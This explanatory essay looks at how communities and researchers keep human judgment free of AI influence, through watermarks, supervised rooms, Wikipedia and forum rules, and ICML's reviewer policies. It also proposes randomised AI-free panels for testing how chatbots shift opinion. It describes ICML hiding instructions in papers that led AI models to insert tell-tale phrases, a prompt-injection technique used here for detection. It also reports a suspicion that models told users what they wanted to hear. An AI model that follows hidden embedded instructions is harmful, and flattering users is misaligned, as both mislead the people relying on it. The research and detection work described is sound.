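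Writing is harder to verify, because no device can detect whether a person composed the words she typed. A keyboard that signed every keystroke would make the process record harder to forge, but Ana could still copy text from her phone. Signing her post shows that she stands by it and that nobody has changed it since, which is valuable for an archive, but it doesn't show that she thought of it.

AI companies can also mark their own output. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Anthropic's Claude now adds a watermark to the text it generates. In one published method, which may differ from Anthropic's, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose a word from one half. A 200-word text without the watermark would contain about 100 words from the favoured halves. Fewer than one in ten million such texts would contain 140 or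 more, so a count that high is very strong evidence that the model produced the wording.

The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence. The writer may have used a model that adds none, or reworded the text until the pattern faded. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers with the watermark switched off. And if a chatbot gives Ana an argument in conversation, a post she later writes in her own words will have no watermark.

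### Rooms without devices

Under supervision, someone watches the writer directly instead of relying on clues in the text. In an invigilated examination, staff check each candidate's identity, keep phones and smartwatches out of reach, watch the room and escort people to the toilet. Candidates still get caught with hidden phones or earpieces, and some send a stand-in. If the rules are followed, the invigilators have seen an identified person write the words without visible help.

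Examinations also depend on keeping the questions secret. A candidate who sees the paper in advance can memorise an answer and reproduce it even under perfect supervision. A patients' group can't use this protection, because everyone has known about the hospital's plan for weeks. Ana could memorise a chatbot's five best objections beforehand and write them out by hand in front of the supervisors.

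Juries come closer to what an enclave would need, since jurors reason together. Most jurors go home each evening under orders not to research the case. In a few heavily publicised trials, the judge sequesters the jury. The jurors then live in a hotel, where court officers screen their news and supervise their calls and visits. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995 lived this way for almost nine months. Sequestration keeps out publicity and outside pressure during the trial, but it can't remove what jurors already believed, so lawyers in American courts question them before the trial begins.

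When a juror consults an outside source, it often comes to light because another juror reports it. In England in 2011, a juror looked up the defendant's past online and told the other jurors, one of whom informed the court. The juror who had looked it up went to prison for six months. Banning devices doesn't prevent every outside consultation. In 1994, four jurors in an English murder trial, staying overnight in a hotel during their deliberations, made a Ouija board and asked the victim who had killed him. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial.

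The papal conclave has some of the strictest rules against outside contact. Cardinals swear an oath, and everyone without a role in the vote leaves the Sistine Chapel. Until they elect a pope, the cardinals may not make calls, exchange letters with outsiders, read newspapers, or follow radio or television. Technicians search for hidden devices, and the cooks, drivers and doctors who serve the cardinals swear secrecy too. For the May 2025 conclave, in which 133 cardinals chose Leo XIV on the second day, the Vatican also switched off its mobile phone network.

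The best-known modern breach came after the 2005 conclave had ended, when an Italian journal published later that year what it presented as a cardinal's diary of the conclave, including vote counts. The conclave's rules stop information from getting out as well as getting in. An enclave that checks AI mainly needs to stop information from getting in. It may have no reason to hide its reasoning once it has finished, and could then publish a full transcript.

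Organisers can also bring AI-written material into a sealed room themselves. If a hospital manager used a chatbot to draft the briefing papers, the patients would spend a weekend without devices discussing facts that AI had selected. The organisers would have to check the papers and ask the expert witnesses how they prepared, again relying on records and honest answers.

### What people bring with them

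Before the 2025 conclave began, the cardinals had met for about two weeks, free to read what they liked and talk to anyone. Members of a patients' group would arrive after years of reading AI-written text and perhaps hundreds of conversations with chatbots. None of the four methods can establish whether that reading and those conversations shaped the views they bring.

Even complete records wouldn't show whether a chatbot changed Ana's opinion of the night-time service, because that depends on what she would think now if she had never used one. Her own account can't settle this, because people often don't notice why they changed their minds. A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect on a group, but it can't identify which members would otherwise have thought differently.

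Dates can at least rule out influence from later models. If Ana signed and timestamped her objections in March, a model released in June can't have influenced them. An enclave could record its members' views before each major release and later use those records to check the new model. But earlier models may still have influenced the records, and the new model may share those models' mistakes.

An enclave could also ask members for their chat histories. These would show whether someone had discussed the subject with a chatbot, and perhaps whether the chatbot had suggested the objection they now raise. But members can delete conversations or use a second service, as did most of the paid survey workers whose ChatGPT histories Sehgal and colleagues examined. A history also omits everything a person read elsewhere. Handing it over may expose illnesses, debts and family quarrels, so many people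 would refuse, and those who agreed might be unusual.

Asking people is simpler, but it is unreliable when they have a reason to hide the answer. Every applicant whom Isley and colleagues studied in 2025 had signed a statement that they had not used AI, yet GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of them as mainly AI-written. False alarms can explain only a small part of that. Panel members who lose nothing by admitting AI use should be more truthful, so organisers would do better to ask without making the answer a condition of entry. Even honest members can report only the influence they know about. A patient, for example, may not know that AI wrote the leaflet in the waiting room.

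Recruiting people who rarely use AI reduces direct exposure without requiring anyone to reconstruct the past. But in the admissions data, AI use was more common among younger and international applicants, so a group of light users might be older and less international than the public it is meant to represent. Organisers could instead recruit separate groups of light and heavy users, keep AI out of both groups' deliberations, and investigate AI's influence if their conclusions differ.

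## What rules have communities and institutions made, and do they work?

Communities that restrict AI mostly regulate the text people submit, and rarely ask about members' earlier conversations with chatbots. Some rules exclude wording generated by AI, some exclude ideas that came from it, and a few try to exclude both. The rules also differ in how anyone would detect a violation.

### Wikipedia

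Wikipedia's volunteers make separate rules for each language edition, and those on the English edition tightened theirs in steps. In August 2025 they let administrators delete obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A guideline from that November barred editors from using AI to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026 they extended the ban to generating or rewriting any article content.

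Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions. Editors may use a model's suggested refinements to their own writing if they check them first and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use AI to translate articles from other language editions if they know the other language well enough to check the translation. The guideline warns that a model asked to copyedit can do more than that and change the meaning of the text, so that the cited sources no longer support it.

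Editors wanted the ban mainly because AI text often breaks Wikipedia's existing rules, such as those requiring verifiable claims and forbidding original research. It also creates work for other people. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, also worried about AI agents that can edit around the clock. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier that month.

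These reasons concern accuracy and workload, and would be much weaker if AI wrote accurate, well-sourced articles. Some editors care about human authorship for its own sake. One of them, Barkeep49, told Adair that it was important to Wikipedians that people write their content.

Wikipedia editors had agreed that something had to change but rejected each earlier proposal as too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). This time they voted 40 to 2 in favour, according to a 404 Media article excerpted by The Living Library. Lebleu told 404 Media that the mood had changed, with "cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (quoted in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, a 2026 column in Wikipedia's newspaper).

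Under the guideline, editors can't punish someone only for sounding like a chatbot, because some people naturally write that way. The guideline recommends also looking at the editor's recent edits and at whether the text follows the content policies. Checking text against those policies avoids much of the trouble with AI detectors, because an editor can look up a citation and see whether it exists and supports the claim. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes staff of a training programme spot-checking new editors' citations in this way. A forum for opinions can't copy this method, because an opinion like Ana's view of the hospital's night-time service has no citation to check.

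Wikipedia's German edition has a stricter rule, which passed by a much closer vote of 208 to 108 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. Some opponents argued that such a large change needed a two-thirds majority, or 211 of the 316 votes. Editors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, but may not copy its suggestions for phrasing. They may also use it for research if they evaluate what it finds, and for translations if they check them fully.

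German Wikipedia's ban also covers discussion pages, where editors argue about what an article should contain. These pages are the part of Wikipedia most like deliberation, yet even some supporters of the ban thought covering them went too far. The English edition already prohibited AI-generated text in such discussions. The Spanish edition's ban lacks the English edition's exceptions, according to Tech Newsday.

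Critics of the German rule said nobody could enforce it without a reliable way to detect AI text. Under the rule, administrators should block people only when the evidence is very clear. That protects innocent editors but probably lets many careful offenders go unnoticed.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI text the 2026 bans have kept out. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI writes a growing share of new Wikipedia articles and notes that policies have developed unevenly across languages. Researchers could therefore compare editions that adopted a ban with similar ones that didn't.

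### Early bans on Stack Exchange

Eighteen of the nearly 180 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange banned AI-generated answers within about four months of ChatGPT's release. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) matched 15 of these with 85 similar communities that had no ban, in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. They estimated the ban's effect by subtracting the change in the communities without a ban from the change in those with one. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if there had been no ban.

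The bans seem to have reduced AI text without eliminating it. An AI detector marked 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-generated. Communities with and without bans had similar rates before the bans, but afterwards the rate fell sharply in those with bans and rose slightly in the others. Some of the fall may be because people got better at disguising AI text.

People asked about 13% more questions after a ban, and the number of answers per question hardly changed. But the share of questions with an answer that the asker accepted within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from a base of about 17%, a drop of roughly one-fifth.

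Both changes occurred in communities about subjects such as culture, the arts and everyday life, while those about science and technology showed no significant change. Ma and colleagues suggest that people value human experience more on cultural and everyday subjects, so they had more reason to ask once they expected a person to answer. Questions and answers also became longer and more personal, which may explain part of the delay.

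The bans therefore didn't drive people away, at least at first. But the study ended in April 2023, when chatbots were far less capable, and it measured whether askers accepted answers, not whether the answers were right. The communities also chose whether to adopt a ban, so those that did may have differed from those that didn't in ways that matching missed. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study, mostly of programming communities, in which both questions and answers declined after a ban.

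### LessWrong and the argument from testimony

The moderators of LessWrong, a forum for long essays about reasoning and AI, worried that readers might not know whose beliefs they were reading. The 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established users to write with AI if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least a minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all.

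LessWrong's LLM policy also required authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice made it close to a ban. The moderators admit in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that they enforced it mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently on existing users".

The new rule, from March 2026, requires authors to put AI output in a marked block that names the model. AI output includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Text that AI only lightly edited doesn't count. Neither do facts, arguments and examples that an author found or developed with AI, as long as the author writes them up in their own words.

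So Ana could take an objection from a chatbot, explain it in her own words and post it on LessWrong without a label, although her post wouldn't count as human-only deliberation.

The moderators partly base the rule on an argument from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which holds that people read each other's words mainly to engage with the thinking behind them. If Ana writes that the plan frightened her more after she read the hospital's leaflet, readers learn something about her and can ask her why. The essay argues that AI text, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it, so people shouldn't share it as if a person had written it.

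For the moderators, it is enough that the named author didn't write the words, and they don't rely on that claim about AI minds. A reader might ask why an author is so confident of some claim, only to learn that the author isn't confident and the wording came from the model. One moderator also argued that people who post a statement implicitly vouch for it as an interesting contribution to the conversation.

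Testimony matters less when readers can check a text without trusting its author. A computer-checked mathematical proof is equally valid whoever wrote it. The argument from testimony also doesn't protect independent judgment, since Ana's post would be honest testimony even if a chatbot had convinced her.

The moderators enforce the rule with software that automatically rejects a post if the text outside the marked blocks scores above a threshold on an AI detector. The software already screened new users' posts, and the moderators extended it to established users and lowered the threshold. They left the line between light and substantial editing to their own judgment ("We'll know it when we see it").

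Some authors objected to the rule. The AI researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose using samples of earlier writing, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have put several of Nanda's most popular posts in AI blocks, and Nanda expected readers to dismiss text in those blocks as machine-made filler. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that people couldn't be trusted to judge this, and that even respected users often got it wrong.

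Another writer used AI to clean up dictation for a long series and, two-thirds of the way through, reported no loss of quality. The writer later reread the transcripts, found them basically useless, and rewrote everything by hand, but mostly blamed the dictation for being too sketchy.

The moderators accepted Nanda's posts. They had not had dictation in mind when they wrote the rule, and the posts had scored zero on the detector. The decision was sensible, but it suggests that the rule is enforced more loosely than it is written. An author whose heavily revised text no longer resembles AI writing will probably get it published without a label. The moderators gave no figures for how many authors do this or how often the detector rejects human writing.

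### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, relies more on disclosure. Authors could open a post by saying that they had substantially edited the AI text and endorsed it, and moderators privately ran a detector to decide which posts needed such a statement. They found the detector accurate enough to begin a trial of automatic labels. Depending on its score, a post gets no label or is labelled as partly, mostly or almost entirely written by AI. The moderators set the score cutoffs cautiously, expecting to miss some posts that contain a little AI text.

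A wrong label does less damage than a wrong rejection because readers can still see the post and judge it. But it is a public accusation that an honest author may find hard to refute. ICLR, the AI conference whose reviews were so heavily AI-written, imposed a much harsher penalty. It required authors to disclose extensive AI use and rejected papers that failed to do so.

Someone who wanted to collect human writing from the forum could leave out the labelled posts. The labels would be less useful for collecting independent judgments, since the detector scores only the wording.

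### ICML's two groups of reviewers

The closest thing to a large trial of enforced human-only judgment was at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference had banned reviewers from using AI in 2025, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). In 2026, it replaced the ban with two policies for its main set of papers. Reviewers under Policy A could not use AI at any stage. Those under Policy B could use it to understand a paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to suggest strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or write it.

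The organisers chose this design because their community was divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of past reviewers. In the survey that offered policies close to the final versions, about 40% strongly preferred to review without AI and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use it. About half said that, as authors, they would insist on reviewers who didn't use AI. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted for this survey replied, so the percentages are rough.

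Authors could choose AI-free reviewing (Policy A) for their own papers, but if they did, any who served as reviewers had to be willing to work without AI too. Respondents overwhelmingly considered this fair. The requirement also helped supply enough reviewers for Policy A, which might otherwise have attracted more papers than its volunteers could review.

To find breaches, the organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that people wouldn't see but that instructed any AI model reading the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was reporting it.

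Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that 506 reviewers under Policy A submitted 795 reviews containing this evidence of AI use. They put the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001. Ordinary AI detectors give far less certainty about individual texts. The method worked because the organisers controlled the document reviewers had to read. A hospital could hide phrases in the briefing papers for a patients' group, but this would catch only members who gave the papers to a chatbot and pasted in its answer.

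The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Policy A covered only some of the conference's reviews, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI was higher. If Policy A covered half the reviews, for example, the rate would be about 2%.

Even that would be a minimum, because the hidden instruction was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and reviewers could easily get round it. In tests, most models followed it more than 80% of the time, but Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless cases. It would also have missed a reviewer who asked a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses and then wrote them up unaided.

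The reviewers under Policy A were also unusually likely to comply, because the organisers assigned it only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. Survey answers from people who preferred Policy B suggested that their breaches under Policy A would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". A community that imposed a ban on everyone should probably expect more breaches.

The organisers could impose a strong penalty because many reviewers also had papers under consideration. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, by 398 of the offending reviewers. They also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. Other people then had to find replacement reviewers, and some of the rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews. A patients' forum would have no comparable penalty because Ana would lose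 little by being banned from it.

The breaches show that some experts use AI even after promising not to, and that organisers can sometimes prove it. The breaches don't show whether reviews written without AI were better, and the organisers explicitly made no judgment about the quality of the reviews they removed.

### Banning words and banning ideas

The table compares these rules using the three most visible grades of AI influence. None of the rules restricts a participant's earlier use of AI or exposure to AI-written text.

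| Rule | AI wrote it | AI edited it | AI supplied facts or arguments | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, articles | Banned, except for checked translations | Checked copyedits allowed, rewriting banned | Not addressed, but claims need sources | Volunteer editors |
| German Wikipedia | Banned, except for checked translations | Only spelling and grammar | Allowed if a person evaluates them | Volunteer editors |
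| LessWrong | Allowed in a marked block | Light edits allowed, heavy ones go in a block | Allowed | Moderators and a detector |
| EA Forum | Allowed, usually with a label | Labelled if the score is high enough | Not addressed | Moderators and a detector |
| ICML Policy A | Banned | Banned, apart from ordinary spelling checkers | Banned | Organisers, using hidden phrases |
| ICML Policy B | Banned | Allowed | Explanations allowed, criticisms banned | Mostly trust |

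LessWrong lets authors use arguments from AI but restricts their use of AI-written text. ICML's Policy B does nearly the opposite, letting reviewers polish their wording with AI but requiring them to come up with the criticism themselves. Policy B is better suited to checking AI systems, because independent objections matter more for that purpose than wording produced without AI.

Policy B is also much harder to enforce. Agarwal and colleagues recognised that allowing AI polishing would make some detection tools unusable, since an honest reviewer's text might also look machine-written. They expected to trust reviewers on some points, as conferences have always trusted them to keep papers confidential.

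Even under Policy A, ICML's *LLM Policy* excuses inadvertent AI use through tools such as web search. A reviewer who searches for a paper's method and reads an AI-written summary above the results still complies, even if AI supplied part of the criticism. To exclude AI-supplied facts, an enclave would have to provide its own search tool or a fixed library.

### School restrictions

Schools can try to influence how people first learn to form judgments. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles restricted students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported. A student who always asks a chatbot for the objections to an argument may get little practice finding them. If the restrictions give students that practice, they could reduce the effects of earlier AI use, which none of the rules in the table addresses.

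Teachers can watch students write an essay in class, but they have little control over homework and have to rely on the same imperfect evidence of AI use as everyone else. The students who break the rule may also be the ones who most need the practice, so the rule could fail to help them even if most students follow it.

The restrictions are less than three months old, so no one can yet have measured a lasting effect on students' judgment. A useful study would follow similar schools with and without restrictions for at least a year, then ask all the students to find the flaws in an unfamiliar argument under supervision.

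## How could a group kept free of AI be used to check AI systems?

A school study of that kind would compare students who use AI with students who don't, and the same comparison could test an AI model. If people who consult a model reach different conclusions from similar people who work without AI, the model is probably influencing them. The AI-free group only has to think about the same question without the model, and doesn't have to check the model's answers for mistakes.

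### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues have come closest to doing this. They used four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023 as a benchmark for judging AI's influence on opinion. In the polls, nationally representative samples totaling 2,460 people rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) before and after deliberating. The researchers used 65 of these proposals, on 12 topics that included tax reform, fossil fuels, ranked-choice voting and how humanlike a chatbot should be.

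They then recruited 4,088 other Americans online and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic before and after a conversation with the model. Three-quarters discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of chatting with an AI at all.

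For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in ratings after talking to a model with the average change after human deliberation. The two were correlated for proposals on US policy (*p* = 0.02) and on chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The researchers found no such correlation among people who had talked about travel. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbots, though some of that change probably came from people answering a little differently the second time.

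The six models influenced people in much the same way. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets (*p* = 0.01), and 12 tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low even if the models don't differ at all. Participants liked some models better than others, rating DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most counts. How much people like a model therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it changes their views.

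The researchers find the similarity between models encouraging, since no single model stood out as a bad influence. But it also means that comparing users of different models could miss an influence that all the models share. To detect such an influence, researchers need to compare these users with people who have used none of the models.

In the polls, human deliberation also shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations hardly changed it. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, but the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told users what they wanted to hear, but haven't tested this.

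This approach assumes that the shifts in deliberative polls are mostly good. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt ask readers to accept that these shifts come mainly from new information, reflection and discussion. That is reasonable, but somebody has to choose what the briefing papers include, and people in a different random sample might have shifted their views differently. A chatbot could also use bad arguments to move people in the same direction as deliberation. The researchers therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate, but don't treat a match as proof that a model's influence is harmless. They also advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

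The human standard was also not entirely free of AI. The 2019 and 2021 polls took place before ChatGPT existed, but the 2023 poll, which was about chatbots, took place after. When it began, 59.5% of its American participants had already used a chatbot, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

### A design for new questions

Past polls can't show what people think about a new question, so an organisation that wants an AI-free standard for that question has to run its own panel. Suppose the health ministry is deciding whether to extend the plan at Ana's hospital nationwide and let an AI model answer patients at night in every hospital. It wants to know what people think of the plan when they have help from AI and when they don't.

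The ministry could recruit by lot in two stages, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes for citizens' assemblies. It would invite a random sample of the population, then select the panel by a second lottery among those who accept, so that the panel matches the public in age, gender and social background. It should also ask those who accept how often they use AI, and match the panel to the public on that. After everyone has agreed to work either with or without AI, the ministry would randomly assign half the panel to each condition. If people could choose, those who already avoid AI would fill the AI-free half.

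Both halves would receive the same briefing papers. People would write these without AI, and supporters and opponents of the plan would check them for balance. Before any discussion, each member would privately record a judgment and the reasons for it, for later comparison.

The members would then spend a weekend discussing the plan in groups of ten and questioning experts. The AI-free half would be supervised and have no devices. The other half would have the same moderators and timetable, but could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The ministry would supply the chatbot if it wanted to test one model, or let people pick their own if it wanted to know the effect of ordinary AI use. At the end, everyone would vote privately, give their reasons and answer factual questions about the service.

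When the ministry compares the two halves, it should count everyone in the half that could use AI, including members who never opened the chatbot, so that the comparison stays random. Including them dilutes the measured effect, as it would have in the essay trial. If half of those with access ignored the chatbot and the rest shifted by ten points, the overall gap would be only five points.

### How many people the panel needs

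Suppose opinion on the plan is close to evenly split, and the ministry wants to detect a five-point gap between the two halves. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a gap that really is five points. The standard values for those two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of people needed in each half is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,568

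or about 1,570. That would be enough if everyone judged alone. But people who discuss a question together influence one another, so ten members of one group provide less information than ten people who have never met. If the correlation between members of the same group is 0.05, the ministry has to multiply the number by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, which gives about 2,270 people in each half. The 0.05 is only an assumption. At 0.10, each half would need nearly 3,000.

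| Gap to detect | People in each half, judging alone | People in each half, in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,270 |
| 10 points | 390 | 570 |
| 15 points | 170 | 250 |
| 20 points | 100 | 140 |

For a five-point gap, the whole panel would have about 4,540 members, nearly twice as many as the four benchmark polls combined. To recruit them, the ministry would need to interview about 34,000 people, assuming the same rates as in the American part of the 2023 poll on chatbots. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people for that part. A third were interested, and 41% of those then invited took part.

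A patients' group of 30, split in two, could reliably detect only a gap of about 50 percentage points between the halves. But a small group can still be useful for the reasons it comes up with, because a good objection is useful even if only one person raises it. If 2% of unaided people would think of asking about children's doses, a group of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If none of the AI-assisted groups raises the point, a pharmacist can check the model's logs to find out whether the omission matters. A panel of 150 may therefore be more useful per person than one of 4,540 for finding what an AI has left out.

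### What a gap between the groups would mean

Suppose 60% of the AI-free half oppose the night-time service, compared with 53% of the half that could use AI. Since the ministry assigned people at random, a gap of this size would be good evidence that access to AI changed their judgments, but it wouldn't show which half was right. The chatbot may have told people, correctly, that tired nurses also get doses wrong, or it may have failed to mention its own dosing errors.

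The factual questions could help show whether the half with AI and the half without it disagree because of a factual mistake or for some other reason. If people with AI underestimate how often the model gives a wrong dose, the ministry can correct them and ask them to vote again. If both halves know the same facts and still disagree, the ministry has no correct answer to check their votes against. It could then compare the reasons people gave, or bring members of both halves together to debate the question without AI.

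Finding no gap wouldn't prove that AI had no influence. A study with 80% power to detect a five-point gap would miss a real gap of that size one time in five. The chatbot might also push supporters and opponents further apart without changing the average, so the ministry should compare the spread of opinion as well as the totals.

Researchers should also choose their main question in advance. If they asked 20 unrelated questions and AI had no effect on any of them, they could still expect one difference between the groups to look significant by chance.

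### People who avoid AI

People who never use AI would be simpler to recruit, but they differ from people who do. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that 70% of people who don't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. Those who never use AI at work were also more worried about people becoming dependent on it, by 62% to 46%. The heaviest users, about 6% of the population, were more often young, male, urban and college-educated.

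On other questions, the heaviest AI users differ little from the public. For example, 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. A panel of people who avoid AI would therefore represent the public well on some questions and badly on others, and the organisers might not know which.

In the American part of the 2023 poll, chatbot users were about 20 points more favourable to humanlike chatbots than non-users were. Chang and colleagues report that such gaps generally narrowed slightly after deliberation.

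Random assignment prevents this problem at the start of a study, but people can still drop out. Heavy AI users might be more likely to leave if they are assigned to the half that must hand over its phones, and the two halves would then no longer be comparable. One remedy is to take everyone's phone and let the AI-assisted half use a chatbot on computers in the room, so that the weekend is about equally inconvenient for both.

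### Influence that members bring with them

Random assignment spreads earlier AI influence evenly between the halves, so the gap measures only what AI does during the weekend. Suppose people have learned from years of AI-written leaflets to worry about slow replies and forget about wrong doses. Both halves would then overlook the doses, and the ministry would find no gap. This is the design's most serious weakness, because an influence that has reached everyone is the one that most needs detecting.

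The ministry could cover more than a weekend by asking a random half of the recruits to give up chatbots for several months beforehand, though they would all still read AI-written text.

Taking part in deliberations may lead people to use AI. Between the two surveys in the 2023 poll, the share of American members who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and Chang and colleagues attribute the rise to the deliberations. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may want to try one. This is a problem for a panel that meets every year, though it does little harm to one that meets only once.

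### Keeping a panel useful for years

A standing panel also becomes less useful over time. Its members learn the experts' usual arguments and one another's views, so after a few years they no longer resemble a random sample of the public. Companies and campaigners learn who the members are and have a reason to try to influence them. The ministry could replace members regularly, survey the public instead, or use judgments that people recorded earlier.

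| Method | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Follows the same people, so organisers can see who changes their mind | Members become experienced and stop resembling the public |
| Rotating panel | Keeps bringing in people who are new to the task | Newcomers bring whatever influence AI has had on the public by then |
| Repeated surveys | Reach many thousands of people and show long trends | People don't deliberate, and may use AI to answer |
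| Archived judgments | Later AI models can't have influenced them | They don't cover new questions, and some go out of date |

If the ministry replaced a third of the panel each year, it could put the same question to new and returning members on the same day. A difference between them would suggest that experience on the panel had changed the returning members. But rotation can't protect the panel from a slow change in the whole population. People who join in 2030 will have lived with chatbots for several years longer than people who joined in 2026 had, so their opinions may already be more like a chatbot's when they join.

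Repeated surveys could track that slower change. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, with the first round as a baseline. But if the public became less worried about dependence over five years, the survey couldn't show whether AI had persuaded people to worry less or they had learned from experience that there was less to fear.

An archive works best for questions that stay the same, such as how many wrong doses are worth accepting for a faster reply. Hewitt and colleagues had to leave immigration and many other issues out of their benchmark because too much had changed in the few years since the last poll. The ministry could ask the rotating panel a few such lasting questions every year and keep the answers out of training data.

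### Decisions such a panel could help with

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four oversight tasks by how well they suit a panel of ordinary people. Such an assembly is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It is badly suited to working out why a system failed, which takes specialists and usually has to happen quickly. In an emergency there may be no time to consult an assembly, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do.

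A panel could set the limit on dosing errors for the night-time service and later review whether hospitals had kept to it. Engineers and pharmacists would investigate each wrong dose.

AI companies face decisions of both kinds. A panel could help write the document that describes how a model should behave, and a comparison like the ministry's could test whether a new model shifts opinion. Kroner Dale and colleagues want companies to report results on their benchmark in model cards, the documents that describe new models at release. That would require a steady supply of new deliberative polls. Because human experiments can't keep up with every release, the researchers plan to test models on simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result.

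This would save a lot of work, but the simulation could miss the problems the human experiment is meant to find. When AI agents debated the two South Korean reactors, most of them ended up on the opposite side from most of the human panel. If a simulation were wrong in the same way as the model under test, it would show nothing unusual, so nobody would run the human experiment.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast companies develop AI. The assembly would be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals would slow down if each could trust the others to do so, and that this trust requires a witness they all find credible. The assembly would be less credible if it relied on advice from the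 models whose development it was trying to pace.

### Public panels that companies have used

No laboratory or government appears to have set or tested a model's behaviour using a panel that excluded AI. But several companies have consulted the public in other ways, and some of their methods would be easy to adapt.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on existing rules or added their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution" of 75 principles and trained a model on it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), about half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The resulting model performed as well as the original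 on standard tests and was less biased. But the participants voted on short statements without discussing them in groups, so the constitution reflects their first opinions more than their considered ones.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objects that the company consulted a few outside experts and the model itself, but not the public. There is a reasonable case for asking a model about rules it will have to apply. But if Claude and its constitution share a blind spot, a panel that worked without AI might find what checking Claude against the constitution won't reveal.

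For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests. A reasoning model ranked the same answers using OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested.

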